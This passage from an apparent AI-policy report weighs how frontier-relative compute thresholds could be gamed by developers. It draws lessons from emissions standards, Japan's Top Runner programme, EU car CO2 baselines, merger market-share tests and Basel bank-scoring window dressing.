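The EU's AI Act also leaves open whether to compare models overall or field by field, and the American decision supports the field-by-field comparison. A model that leads in biology and is mediocre at everything else would then be covered, as someone worried about pathogens would want. The industry's best objection is weaker for AI, because the definition only decides who has duties and doesn't require anyone to build a model that is best at everything.

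### How often the standard moves

Section 112 standards do not automatically tighten as the best performers improve. The EPA must review each standard at least every eight years, but it need not recalculate what the best 12% achieve. *National Association for Surface Finishing v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015) concerned chromium emissions from more than a thousand metal-finishing facilities, whose original standards dated from 1995. Environmental groups argued that any revision should begin with a new calculation, but the D.C. Circuit followed its earlier decisions and held that the Act did not require one.

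The reviews run late. In 2003, the EPA based its standards for steel mills on the five best mills. In 2020, it finished reviews that the D.C. Circuit (2026) called "long overdue" and concluded that the standards didn't need to change. The EPA later extended mills' deadlines for certain emission standards, explaining that problems with the standards made the original dates technologically infeasible. The court allowed the extension, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

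Regulators can also loosen a standard. In February 2026 the EPA repealed most of its 2024 updates for power plants and restored the 2012 limits, as JD Supra's *EPA Rolls Back Power Plant Air Toxics Updates* reports. The Act requires revisions "as necessary", and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026) explains that, where the remaining health risk is low, the EPA now considers an update necessary only if it costs industry relatively little.

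The EPA can use old data even when it recalculates a standard. After the 2016 ruling, it had to replace 34 boiler standards. It finished in 2022 but deliberately used data collected by 2013, although newer figures would have made some of the limits stricter. The D.C. Circuit upheld this choice in *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). If the EPA had to use all the data it held up to the day of publication, one late report from a single boiler could force it to start over.

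A fixed snapshot date is therefore easy to defend in law, but it doesn't determine the limit. Using the same set of old data, the EPA named a different boiler as the best performer for hydrogen chloride, and that limit became 100 times stricter.

In the same case, the court held that a plant is "new" only if construction began after the EPA first proposed the standard in question. U.S. Sugar had spent $65 million on a boiler that met the strictest limits in force when it opened in 2019. The EPA then classed it as new under standards proposed in 2020, which would have required tens of millions of dollars in changes. AI developers would want the same protection for a run already under way, which is an argument for dating runs by when they start.

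Slow updating weakens the ratchet effect. A plant that improves this year will probably not face a stricter minimum as a result for many years, if ever. Updating a frontier-relative AI rule this slowly would defeat its purpose.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

In 1998 Japan introduced the Top Runner Programme, which sets efficiency targets based on the best products already for sale. It covers 31 kinds of equipment and vehicles, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *Top Runner Programme*. Officials and advisers identify the most efficient product in a class, consider how much further the technology could improve, and set a target. Enforcement has begun 3 to 11 years later.

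A manufacturer complies if the average efficiency of what it sells, weighted by sales, reaches the target:

Σ (units sold × efficiency) / Σ units sold ≥ target

As the IEA notes, this lets a company keep some inefficient products in its range if it sells enough efficient ones.

The target can exceed the best product's performance. For small air conditioners, the 2010 target was 3% to 4% above the best models of 2005, according to the IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*. The subcommittee that discussed the standard considered this improvement feasible.

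The table combines results from the Energy Conservation Center, Japan, published by ECCJ (2006), with later ones from APEC, the forum for Asia-Pacific economies.

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television sets | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
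| Rice cookers | 2003–2008 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Small air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |

The percentages are not all comparable. The 55.2% for refrigerators is a fall in electricity use, from 647 to 290 kilowatt-hours a year. The 67.8% for air conditioners is a rise in cooling or heating per unit of electricity, equivalent to using about 40% less electricity for the same output. Japan has also revised some of its test methods to reflect actual use better, which suggests that the earlier figures somewhat overstated efficiency.

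These results don't settle whether leaders held back to make the next target easier. Manufacturers beat the forecast in seven of the eight rows, and bigEE, an energy-efficiency information platform, credits the programme and its labels with a 9.5% rise in appliance makers' research spending. Both findings suggest that leaders didn't hold back, but a company could also beat the forecast by hiding its best technology until officials had set the target and then releasing it, or by persuading officials to expect too little. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing what companies launched just before and just after each target was set, and the published totals don't allow that.

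The one shortfall was in small air conditioners, which missed their forecast in the years after the large gains of the first round. Those gains had probably used up the cheaper improvements, so the shortfall fits an industry that was really trying better than one that was holding technology back.

There is better evidence that carmakers gamed the weight classes. Japan's fuel-economy target dropped in steps as a car's weight increased. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found cars bunched just past the weights at which the target dropped. They estimated that carmakers had made about a tenth of cars heavier in response, by about 110 kilograms on average. If an AI law set a separate threshold for specialised models, developers would probably start describing their models as specialised.

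### Free permits from the best tenth

The European Union's emissions trading system requires industrial plants to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU gives some allowances away to keep industry from moving abroad. The number a plant gets for free is roughly its past output multiplied by a benchmark for its product. The EU first set each benchmark at the average emissions per unit of output among the most efficient 10% of plants in 2007 and 2008.

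A plant that improves may lower the benchmark and so reduce its own free allowances. With many plants in the top group, this loss is small compared with what the plant saves by emitting less. Suppose a cement works makes a million tonnes of clinker a year and cuts its emissions by 0.02 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. It needs 20,000 fewer allowances, worth €1.4 million at €70 each. If the works is one of 20 installations in the top group and the EU updates the benchmark at once, the group's average falls by 0.001 tonnes per tonne. The works then loses 1,000 free allowances, worth €70,000, or 5% of what it saved.

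If the works were the only installation in the top group, it would lose all 20,000 and gain nothing. Dijkstra and colleagues found this weakness in schemes where the best performer alone sets everyone's price. In general, when the reference group has n equal members, each bears 1/n of the penalty for its own progress.

The EU updates the benchmarks by formula. For 2021 to 2025, it measured how fast the best tenth had improved since 2007–08 and projected that annual rate, r, over 15 years:

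new benchmark = old benchmark × (1 − 15r)

The law kept the annual reduction rate, r, between 0.2% and 1.6%. The best tenth of cement clinker plants had improved by about 0.64% a year, so the clinker benchmark fell from 0.766 to 0.693 allowances per tonne. The best ironmaking plants had barely changed, but the minimum rate still lowered their benchmark by 3%. An industry whose members agreed not to improve would therefore still have lost some allowances. For 2026 to 2030, the EU raised the limits to 0.3% and 2.5%.

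### The carmakers' starting point

In 2017 the European Commission proposed carbon dioxide limits for new cars in 2025 and 2030. It expressed them as cuts of 15% and 30% from a 2021 starting point because Europe was changing its laboratory test. Under the old test, known as NEDC, the industry already had a target of 95 grams per kilometre. The new one, WLTP, was more realistic and gave higher numbers, and nobody yet knew how much higher. The Commission planned to convert the old target once the data came in:

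2021 starting point = old-test target × (new-test average in 2020 / old-test average in 2020)

Until 2021, regulators judged compliance on the old test, so a manufacturer could report high values on the new test without penalty, and every extra gram of CO2 it reported would make its later limits easier to meet. *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* (2018), by the Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, says the Commission had "unintentionally created a huge incentive" to do so. The institute had analysed the problem in October 2017, before anyone produced evidence of manipulation.

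That evidence came in July 2018, in a Commission paper that the campaign group Transport & Environment obtained. Manufacturers were adjusting gear shifts and testing cars with depleted batteries, both of which increase fuel use. They were also declaring higher emissions than they had measured. According to Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal*, the test conditions added about 5% and the declarations another 4.5%. The table applies those figures to a car that would emit 100 grams per kilometre in a proper test.

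| Starting point | Grams per km | Limit after a 15% cut | Real cut | Limit after a 30% cut | Real cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper test | 100 | 85 | 15% | 70 | 30% |
| Test conditions altered | 105 | 89 | 11% | 73.5 | 26.5% |
| Declared value raised as well | 110 | 93.5 | 6.5% | 77 | 23% |

An exaggeration of 10% would have removed more than half of the first cut.

*EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (Müller, 2018) reported that manufacturers denied any trickery. A company has an innocent reason to declare slightly higher emissions than it measures, since cars from the production line must later match the declared value. But this doesn't explain the depleted batteries, and all the distortions favoured the manufacturers.

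In December 2018 the EU revised the procedure for relating results from the two tests, and the regulation it adopted in 2019 calculated the starting point from measured values instead of declared ones. Both corrections were necessary, because measured values alone would still have included the 5% from altered test conditions. In *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values*, the International Council on Clean Transportation expected the ratio between the tests to change for cars approved from 2019. It also complained that public data did not separate measured from declared values, so outsiders could not check either.

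This is the closest real case to a limit on AI growth measured from each company's own starting level, like the one the SAFE AI Act might create. It supports the prediction that companies would raise their starting figures, so the law should define the starting figure as one an auditor has measured by a fixed method.

A starting date in the past would be safer still, but Europe couldn't use one because too few cars had taken the new test. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it based a growth limit on a new measure of capability. It could avoid this by collecting results under the new measure for a year or two before announcing the limit.

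### Agreements not to advance

A leader that holds back alone risks losing customers to a rival. That risk largely disappears if all the leaders hold back together, which carmakers in both Europe and North America have been accused of doing.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share patents on such equipment. According to the complaint, they also agreed on when to install it, so that none would do so before the others.

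A 1960 California law gave carmakers a reason to wait, because it made controls compulsory on new cars only after a state board had approved at least two devices. If no carmaker offered a device, the duty might never begin. The carmakers told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the board approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers then said they could equip their 1966 models.

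The federal case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine, but they had to stop any agreement to delay pollution controls. The conspiracy remains an allegation because there was no trial. The California episode is stronger evidence, since the deadline moved as soon as outsiders could set the reference.

On 8 July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had broken competition law between 2009 and 2014, and the companies admitted it. Their diesel cars cleaned nitrogen oxides from the exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A larger tank or a higher dose allows more thorough cleaning. At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges and shared an understanding of how much AdBlue their cars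 would use. Each then knew that the others would not compete by cleaning the exhaust better than the law required.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel that concerned only technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing.

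The legal limit on nitrogen oxides was a fixed number, so the German companies were not trying to influence a moving standard. The case is evidence that leading firms can agree to hold back a technology for five years, but not that a frontier-relative rule would make them do it. A compute band gives A and B a shared interest in a low line, but delaying a much better model would cost them far more than the carmakers saved with smaller AdBlue tanks. They would lose less money by agreeing on how to report their runs. Inspectors might not notice if two companies used the same convenient accounting method, but one of the companies could reveal the agreement, as Daimler did. An AI law could offer a pardon like Daimler's to the first company that reports an agreement to misstate compute.

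### How AI differs

Under section 112, Top Runner and emissions trading systems, a leader's progress makes the standard stricter for its rivals. A company can burden its competitors by building a cleaner plant or a more efficient refrigerator, which partly offsets the temptation to hold back. Under a compute band, A's larger training run instead exempts C. Japan's good results are therefore weak evidence of how A would behave. They are more relevant to a rule requiring every developer to match the best safety practice in the industry, because a leader that improved would raise the standard for everyone else.

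Measurement is also easier outside AI. An official can buy a refrigerator and test it, or return to a kiln next year and measure its emissions again. A training run happens only once, so an official can check only the records it leaves. The carmakers' figures were still wrong, even though anyone could test the cars.

The most serious difference is the number of leaders. More than 500 brick kilns operated when the EPA wrote its standards, so the best-performing 12% numbered about 60. Under the Act's rule for small categories, the "best five" among A, B, C, D and E would be the whole industry.

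A smaller average might still help. Suppose the reference is the geometric mean of the largest runs of the top three developers, which multiplies the three figures and takes the cube root. An ordinary average would not work as well, because A's run is so much larger than the others that it would dominate the result. With the geometric mean, doubling A's run raises the line by only 26%. After A's new run the reference is

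(1.2 × 10^27 × 3 × 10^26 × 9 × 10^25)^(1/3) ≈ 3.2 × 10^26

With k = 1, the line is 3.2 × 10^25 and the rule covers A, B, C and D. If A falsely reports 8 × 10^26, the line falls to 2.8 × 10^25 and nobody's status changes. But a line at k = 1 is about a thirty-eighth of the largest run. If the drafter raises the line by narrowing the band to k = 0.5, the true line is 1.0 × 10^26, which excludes C. The same false report then lowers the line to 8.8 × 10^25, and the rule covers C again. Averaging three developers reduces the leader's influence, but it cannot protect against false reports as well as averaging 60 kilns does.

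## Market-share tests in competition law and size scores for banks

With so few AI developers, the leader has a lot of influence even over a threshold based on the average of the top three. Competition law and bank regulation instead compare a firm with a total, such as all sales in a market or all lending by the world's large banks. A firm's share of that total also depends on its rivals' figures, so the firm can cross a legal threshold even if its own figures stay the same.

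### Presumptions from market share

Under EU competition law, a company is dominant if it can act largely without regard to its competitors and customers. Dominance is legal, but it brings extra duties, such as not selling below cost to drive out a rival. In 1991 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about AKZO, a Dutch chemicals company that had tried to do this to a small British competitor. The court held that a market share of 50% is in itself evidence of dominance, "save in exceptional circumstances". German law presumes dominance at 40%.

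Germany also presumes that a group is dominant if up to three companies together hold 50% of a market, or up to five hold two thirds. The companies can rebut this by showing, for example, that they compete substantially with one another. A similar clause could settle how many models belong to the leading group under the EU's AI Act.

American law applies a similar presumption to mergers. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two banks that would have held at least 30% of the banking business in their area once combined. It held that a merger is presumptively illegal if it creates a firm with an undue market share and significantly increases concentration. The court did not name the smallest share that would be too large, but it said that 30% clearly was.

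The Justice Department and the FTC turned this into numbers in their *Merger Guidelines* (2023), which the FTC was still using in January 2026, including for AI deals, as Brown (2026) reports in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*. The main measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of all the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single firm has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC issue final 2023 merger guidelines* explains. Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight. If firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab.

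The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. The 2010 guidelines set these figures at 200 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Suppose six firms have shares of 30%, 20%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The HHI is 2,050. If the firms with 15% and 10% merge, it rises by 300 to 2,350. The merger would be presumed illegal under the current guidelines but not under the 2010 ones.

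The presumption also applies if the merged firm's share exceeds 30% and the merger raises the index by more than 100. National Law Review's *US antitrust agencies release 2023 merger guidelines* gives the example of a company with 25% buying a rival with 5%. That raises the index by 250, but the combined share is exactly 30%, so strictly the buyer would need a little more to trigger the presumption. The Philadelphia merger would have raised the index by about 600, six times the increase the guidelines require.

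When the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons tried to merge, their economic expert called the new, lower thresholds "unreasonably low" and used the 2010 figures, but the court disagreed, according to Wohlleben's *The Structural Presumption* (2025). However, Covington's *Considering judicial treatment of the 2023 merger guidelines* (2025) finds that almost all written opinions citing the 2023 guidelines do so for points that earlier versions also contained, most prominently the structural presumption.

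### The dispute over the denominator

Suppose a German company has sales of 45. If total sales in its market are 100, its share is 45% and the law presumes that it is dominant. If they are 150, its share is 30% and the presumption does not apply. The two sides may agree on the company's sales and argue instead about which other products belong in the market.

Widening the market lowers the HHI proportionally more than it lowers the firms' shares, because the HHI is a sum of squared shares. In the merger example, suppose the market has sales of 100 and the court widens it to include another 50 by many tiny firms. Each original firm's share falls by a third, so the HHI after the merger falls from 2,350 to little more than 1,040, and the increase caused by the merger falls from 300 to 133. The presumption no longer applies, even though the merging firms haven't changed.

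Drafters of a frontier-relative rule make the same choice when they decide whether unreleased and foreign models count. C's model took 7.5% as much compute as the reference run if A's new model counts, 15% if A's older model is the largest that counts, and 30% if B's is. With a band of one order of magnitude, C is outside it in the first case and inside it in the other two, even if everyone reports their figures accurately.

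In a market-share test, adding firms to the comparison always helps a firm that wants to escape the rule. Adding models to the comparison in a compute band also helps a developer escape, because it can only raise the largest run. The EU AI Act compares a model with a leading group, and enlarging that group can make the law harder to avoid. A newcomer has to match one of the two models in a group of two, but may only have to match the tenth model in a group of ten. A follower that wants to avoid the law would therefore argue for a narrow group under the AI Act and a wide one under a compute band.

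### The Cellophane case

In a famous dispute of this kind, the American government accused the chemicals company du Pont of monopolising cellophane, the clear wrapping film. Du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but it argued that cellophane competed with waxed paper, foil and other flexible wrappings, and that it had less than 20% of that wider market. The Supreme Court agreed in 1956, mainly because many customers would switch to other wrappings if cellophane became slightly more expensive.

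Economists now call this reasoning the Cellophane fallacy. A monopolist raises its price until a further increase would lose too many customers to be worthwhile. At that price, customers are ready to switch, so other products look like close substitutes, but they may look that way only because the monopolist has already raised its price.

Suppose a roll of wrapping film costs 40 cents to make and customers buy 100 − p rolls a day at a price of p cents. A monopolist would maximize its profit by charging 70 cents, earning $9.00 a day. Raising that price by 5% would cut the daily profit to $8.88, so other wrappings appear to keep the price in check. A 5% increase from the competitive price of 40 cents, however, would raise the daily profit from zero to $1.16. The film is therefore a market of its own, but the test shows this only if it starts from the competitive price.

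A regulator could make a similar mistake by measuring the frontier from released models. If A keeps its best model in-house, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026, and sells a weaker one, C's model may look nearly as good as the best in the world. The small gap results from A's decision about what to release, so it is poor evidence of how far ahead A is.

The right starting point depends on the legal question. In merger cases, it is usually the current price, because the court wants to know whether the merger would raise it. Released models are a sensible starting point for an export rule that exempts whatever foreigners can already download, but a bad one for deciding which developer is ahead.

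### When other evidence outweighs the share

Courts limit the damage from a badly defined market by treating the market share as a starting point. In merger cases, American courts generally follow a sequence that the D.C. Circuit set out in *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990). The government first uses market shares to establish a presumption against the merger. The companies then answer with evidence that the shares are misleading, and they need more of it when the figures are stronger. If they succeed, the government has to persuade the court with additional evidence.

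That case involved underground drilling rigs. American mines bought so few of them that one order for several rigs could move a supplier from last place to first. The court allowed the merger despite very high concentration. Shares of AI training compute would be just as unstable, because a single run can account for most of a year's total.

In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers even though their past sales suggested it would harm competition. The acquired company had committed most of its reserves under long-term contracts, so it had little coal left to compete with, and its past sales overstated its future strength. Training compute can mislead in the same way when a model took a large training run to build but newer methods have since overtaken it.

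A frontier-relative law could also use the band to create a presumption, as the EU AI Act does with its fixed figure. C would be covered unless it showed that its model's abilities were far behind the leaders'. This would help with models that the line covers by mistake, but not with dangerous models that it misses. American agencies can challenge a merger below their thresholds if other evidence shows harm, and an AI regulator would need a similar power over models below the line.

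C would also need a way to check A's compute, since it can only have its own model tested. In merger litigation, courts often let the parties' outside lawyers and experts see competitors' confidential sales data on condition that they don't share it with their clients. An AI law could give C's outside experts access to the reference figure on the same condition.

Rebuttal takes time, however. The FTC sued to stop the Kroger merger in February 2024 and won an injunction that December. A threshold recalculated each quarter would have moved three times during those ten months. A developer's duties should therefore continue while the regulator considers the developer's evidence, and the regulator should have a short deadline to decide.

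### Fixed thresholds in the Digital Markets Act

The EU moved away from market shares when it wrote the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that imposes special duties on large online platforms, or "gatekeepers". A company presumptively qualifies if it meets both a financial test and a user test:

- Its annual EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same platform service in at least three member states.
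- The service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years.

Nobody has to define a market to apply these numbers, and a rival's growth doesn't change them. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should disregard economic arguments about market definition. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, argued that it was a challenger to bigger platforms, but the EU's General Court upheld its designation in July 2024.

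Companies can rebut the presumption "exceptionally", wording that the AI Act later reused. In practice, successful rebuttals have not been very rare. The Commission designated 22 services in September 2023, and by February 2024 it had accepted that seven others, including Gmail, Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, were not gateways despite their size. Microsoft had stressed how small Bing was compared with Google, so the rebuttal reintroduced a comparison with the market leader.

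Fixed thresholds give companies a reason to split their services. Article 13 forbids a platform to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around the thresholds, whether by contract, technology or any other means. If a company does so, the Commission can still designate it. Suppose a messaging service with 60 million EU users became two linked apps with 30 million each. Neither app would meet the user test, but the Commission could treat them as one if the company had split them to avoid the test.

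A drafter could copy the Digital Markets Act's rule against avoidance for a fixed compute threshold with few changes. In a frontier-relative rule, it would leave the same gap as the merger-filing rule against avoidance, because it covers only a company's attempts to escape its own designation. That scope is enough for the Digital Markets Act, since splitting one platform cannot change another platform's duties.

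### How the Basel Committee scores banks

Bank supervisors kept a relative test. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for national bank supervisors, identifies the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system. These global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, must fund themselves with extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. This extra requirement is called a surcharge.

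The score measures a bank's share of worldwide activity in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border business, links with other financial firms, services that would be hard to replace, and complexity. Most categories combine several indicators. For each indicator, the calculation is

indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount / total for a worldwide sample of large banks

A bank with 2% of the total therefore gets 200 points. The table works through an invented bank.

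| Category | Average share of the totals | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.00% | 200 |
| Cross-border business | 3.00% | 300 |
| Links with other financial firms | 2.40% | 240 |
| Services hard to replace | 1.50% | 150 |
| Complexity | 2.65% | 265 |
| **Score (average)** | | **231** |

The score places the bank in one of several ranges, called buckets.

| Score | Surcharge, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
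|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. If the bank in the example has €500 billion in risk-weighted assets, its surcharge is €7.5 billion. If its score were two points lower, it would fall into the bucket below and its surcharge would be €5 billion.

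The Committee traditionally uses each bank's balance-sheet figures from the end of its financial year, usually 31 December. The 2025 assessment used figures for the end of 2024 and named 29 banks. According to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*, Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up a bucket from the year before, and Deutsche Bank moved down one.

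New surcharges from that list take effect in January 2027, two years after the date of the data, which would be far too long a delay for AI.

### What banks do at year-end

A bank just above a bucket boundary can greatly reduce its surcharge by shrinking for a few days, a practice researchers call window dressing. Complexity is the average of three indicators, one of which is the face value of certain derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). Suppose the bank has 300 points on that indicator. If it cuts these contracts by 10% in late December, it loses about 30 points on the indicator, 10 on complexity and 2 overall. That brings its overall score down to 229 and reduces its surcharge by €2.5 billion, and it can rebuild the business in January.

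Under a relative score, one bank's window dressing also raises other banks' scores. If every other bank cut its derivatives by 10% and this one did not, its share would rise from 3% to 3.3%, and its total score from 231 to about 233. A bank near a boundary that did no window dressing could move up a bucket because its competitors had shrunk.

Several studies have found such behaviour. In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), Behn, Mangiante and colleagues found that systemically important banks cut a range of activities at year-end and received lower surcharges as a result. Banks cut more when they had more to gain and when their balance sheets were easier to adjust. The researchers warn that these cuts may distort the banks' ranking as well as their scores.

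*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, by Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, studies banks in the European Union. Its abstract, as reproduced by Mondo Visione, reports that some banks' year-end reductions were large enough to lower their surcharge or let them escape designation. Banks with stronger capital ratios did less window dressing, as did those that already faced higher national surcharges. If a bank's national surcharge is larger than its Basel surcharge, a lower Basel score may save it no money.

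*Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) gives the clearest estimate of the effect's size. It attributes about half of the year-end fall in privately negotiated derivatives to the scoring rules. That half equals about 3% to 5% of worldwide activity each year, which implies a total fall of about 6% to 10%.

The full study, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (2024), uses an unusually extensive set of data on individual banks and a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that faces an incentive with the change over the same period in a group that does not. If derivatives fell by 10% in the first group and 5% in the second, the ordinary December slowdown would explain 5 percentage points of the first group's fall, and the incentive could explain the other 5.

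Industry groups dispute this reading. *GSIB scores and window dressing*, published by the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest American banks, examined US data from 2018 to 2023. It found no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" that these banks systematically window-dress their figures, and suggested that other economic forces may affect large and small banks alike. The trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA also told the Basel Committee that it lacked robust evidence.

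Banks would probably shrink somewhat in late December even without a size score, because customers trade less then and some countries charge bank levies on year-end balance sheets. An expert quoted in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* notes that other companies tidy their accounts at year-end too. Comparing groups of banks removes these causes only if they affect both groups equally, but the largest banks may serve customers, such as hedge funds, that cut back more than others in December.

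However, "incontrovertible" is too high a standard for setting policy, and results for American banks need not contradict those for Europe or the world. Holidays also do not easily explain why banks with more to gain shrink more. The studies make a good case that banks respond to the score, though exactly how much they respond is less certain.

They also support the prediction that A would wait a few days for a snapshot date to pass, because they show that large regulated firms time their activity when they can do so easily. They are weaker evidence about the size of training runs, because a bank can shrink in December and grow back in January, but a developer that trains a smaller model has to use it until it trains another.

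### Replacing the snapshot with an average

In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report full-year averages instead of year-end values. According to Retail Banker International, the committee considered averaging daily, month-end or quarter-end figures, preferred daily ones, and planned to start on 1 January 2027. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to address window dressing, along with a consultation on the entire scoring method.

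With month-end figures, a bank could still manipulate its score, but it would have to shrink on twelve days a year instead of one. A daily average leaves no particular date to target. If the bank in the example cut its derivatives by 10% for ten days, its average for the year would fall by less than 0.3%, far too little to change its bucket. However, banks must then calculate every indicator each day, to a standard that a supervisor can check.

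If a bank's activity is unusually low on 31 December, that day's figure understates the bank's importance, whether the cause is manipulation or the holidays. Averaging across dates corrects for both, so a supervisor can adopt it without proving that anyone cheated.

An AI regulator could average the reference run in the same way, by taking the largest run to date on each day of the past year, averaging those figures and recalculating the line daily. When A finishes its run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, the average would start to climb from 6 × 10^26. After about six months it would reach 9 × 10^26, above which the rule no longer covers C. If A finished three days later, C would stay covered for three more days, rather than the 91 more that the same delay could bring under a quarterly snapshot. Developers could also anticipate changes in the line, because it could no longer double overnight.

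The drawback of averaging is a wider band, as with infrequent snapshots. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the average over the past year is only about half the current largest run, so a threshold set at a tenth of the average is about a twentieth of that run. The drafter can correct for this by choosing a smaller k. Averaging does not correct for false reports, because a false figure makes the average false too.

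### One large firm in the total

Basel's totals include dozens of large banks, so no single bank can move them far. If a bank with 5% of every total doubles in size, the totals rise by 5% and every other bank's score falls by nearly 5%. That would still lower the score of the bank in the earlier example from 231 to 220, moving it to a lower bucket without any change in its own business.

The effect is far stronger among AI developers. The table gives each developer's share of a total made up of everyone's largest run.

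| Developer | Share before A's new run | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 72% |
| B | 28% | 18% |
| C | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| D | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| E | 1.9% | 1.2% |

If the law covered developers with at least 6% of the total, it would cover A, B and C before the run and only A and B afterwards, the same result as a band of one order of magnitude. A could keep C covered by reporting at most 1.04 × 10^27, an understatement of 13%, whereas the band requires one of 25%. The exact percentage depends on the cutoff, but measuring against a total doesn't dilute the leader's influence when the leader makes up most of that total. The HHI for these five developers is about 4,100 before A's run and 5,600 after, far above the 1,800 at which the American merger presumption can apply.

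A group test like Germany's has the same weakness. If the frontier group were defined as the smallest set of developers that together have two thirds of the total, it would contain A and B before the run but only A afterwards, because A had pulled ahead.

A share test would also require the regulator to collect figures from developers the law doesn't otherwise cover, so that it can calculate the total and see who is approaching the threshold. Banks face a similar burden. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, reports that raising the reporting threshold to €350 billion could exempt 24 banks, or 60% of an additional group that reports.

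Regulators can remove the leader's influence by measuring each firm against a fixed total. American supervisors calculate each large bank's surcharge by two methods, the relative Basel method and one that uses fixed values based on data from 2012 and 2013, and apply the higher result. Under the fixed method, a bank's growth cannot lower anyone else's score. In the AI example, C would keep its 8.5% whatever A did.

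With fixed values, however, banks' scores rise as the banks grow with the economy and inflation, even if their share of world banking stays the same. Six American banks now face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method, and the rise in scores has probably contributed to this gap, which Walker (2026) describes in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*.

In March 2026 the US Federal Reserve proposed changes that include averaging and indexing, as *G-Sib capital surcharge* explains. Indexing would update the fixed values as the economy grows. By December the Fed was preparing to finalise the rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

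One part of the American score divides a bank's short-term borrowing from financial markets, which can disappear quickly in a crisis, by its risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve also proposed to stop dividing by risk-weighted assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed the change, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns.

If two banks each borrow $300 billion, and one has risk-weighted assets of $1,500 billion and the other $500 billion, their ratios of borrowing to risk-weighted assets are 20% and 60%. Without the division, their borrowing counts equally, so the larger bank loses its advantage. AI developers would have similar reasons to disagree if a law divided a model's training compute by, say, the developer's total compute. A company with huge data centres would then have a lower ratio than a smaller rival that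 had trained the same model.

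## Deciding who may move the line, how fast and in which direction

The Federal Reserve can change how it scores banks by issuing a regulation, without a new act of Congress. Anyone drafting an AI law has to decide whether an official should have the same power over the compute line. The alternatives are a formula that adjusts the line automatically and a number that stays fixed until the legislature passes a new law. A formula is fastest, but a leading developer can influence it through its training runs. Officials and legislators are slower, and companies that prefer the current line can lobby them to delay changing it.

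### How long a rulemaking takes

In the United States, an agency that wants to change a binding definition normally has to go through notice and comment, which means publishing a proposal, letting the public comment, responding to the comments and publishing a final rule. The rule takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024).

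*Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives estimates from several agencies, ranging from six months to over four years. The Food and Drug Administration puts its average at 3.5 years, and the Department of Transportation puts its average at 1.5 years.

The table shows how far AI would advance in that time if the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI projects, and better algorithms bring a sixfold gain each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. At the start, the line is a tenth of the largest run, and some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to produce.

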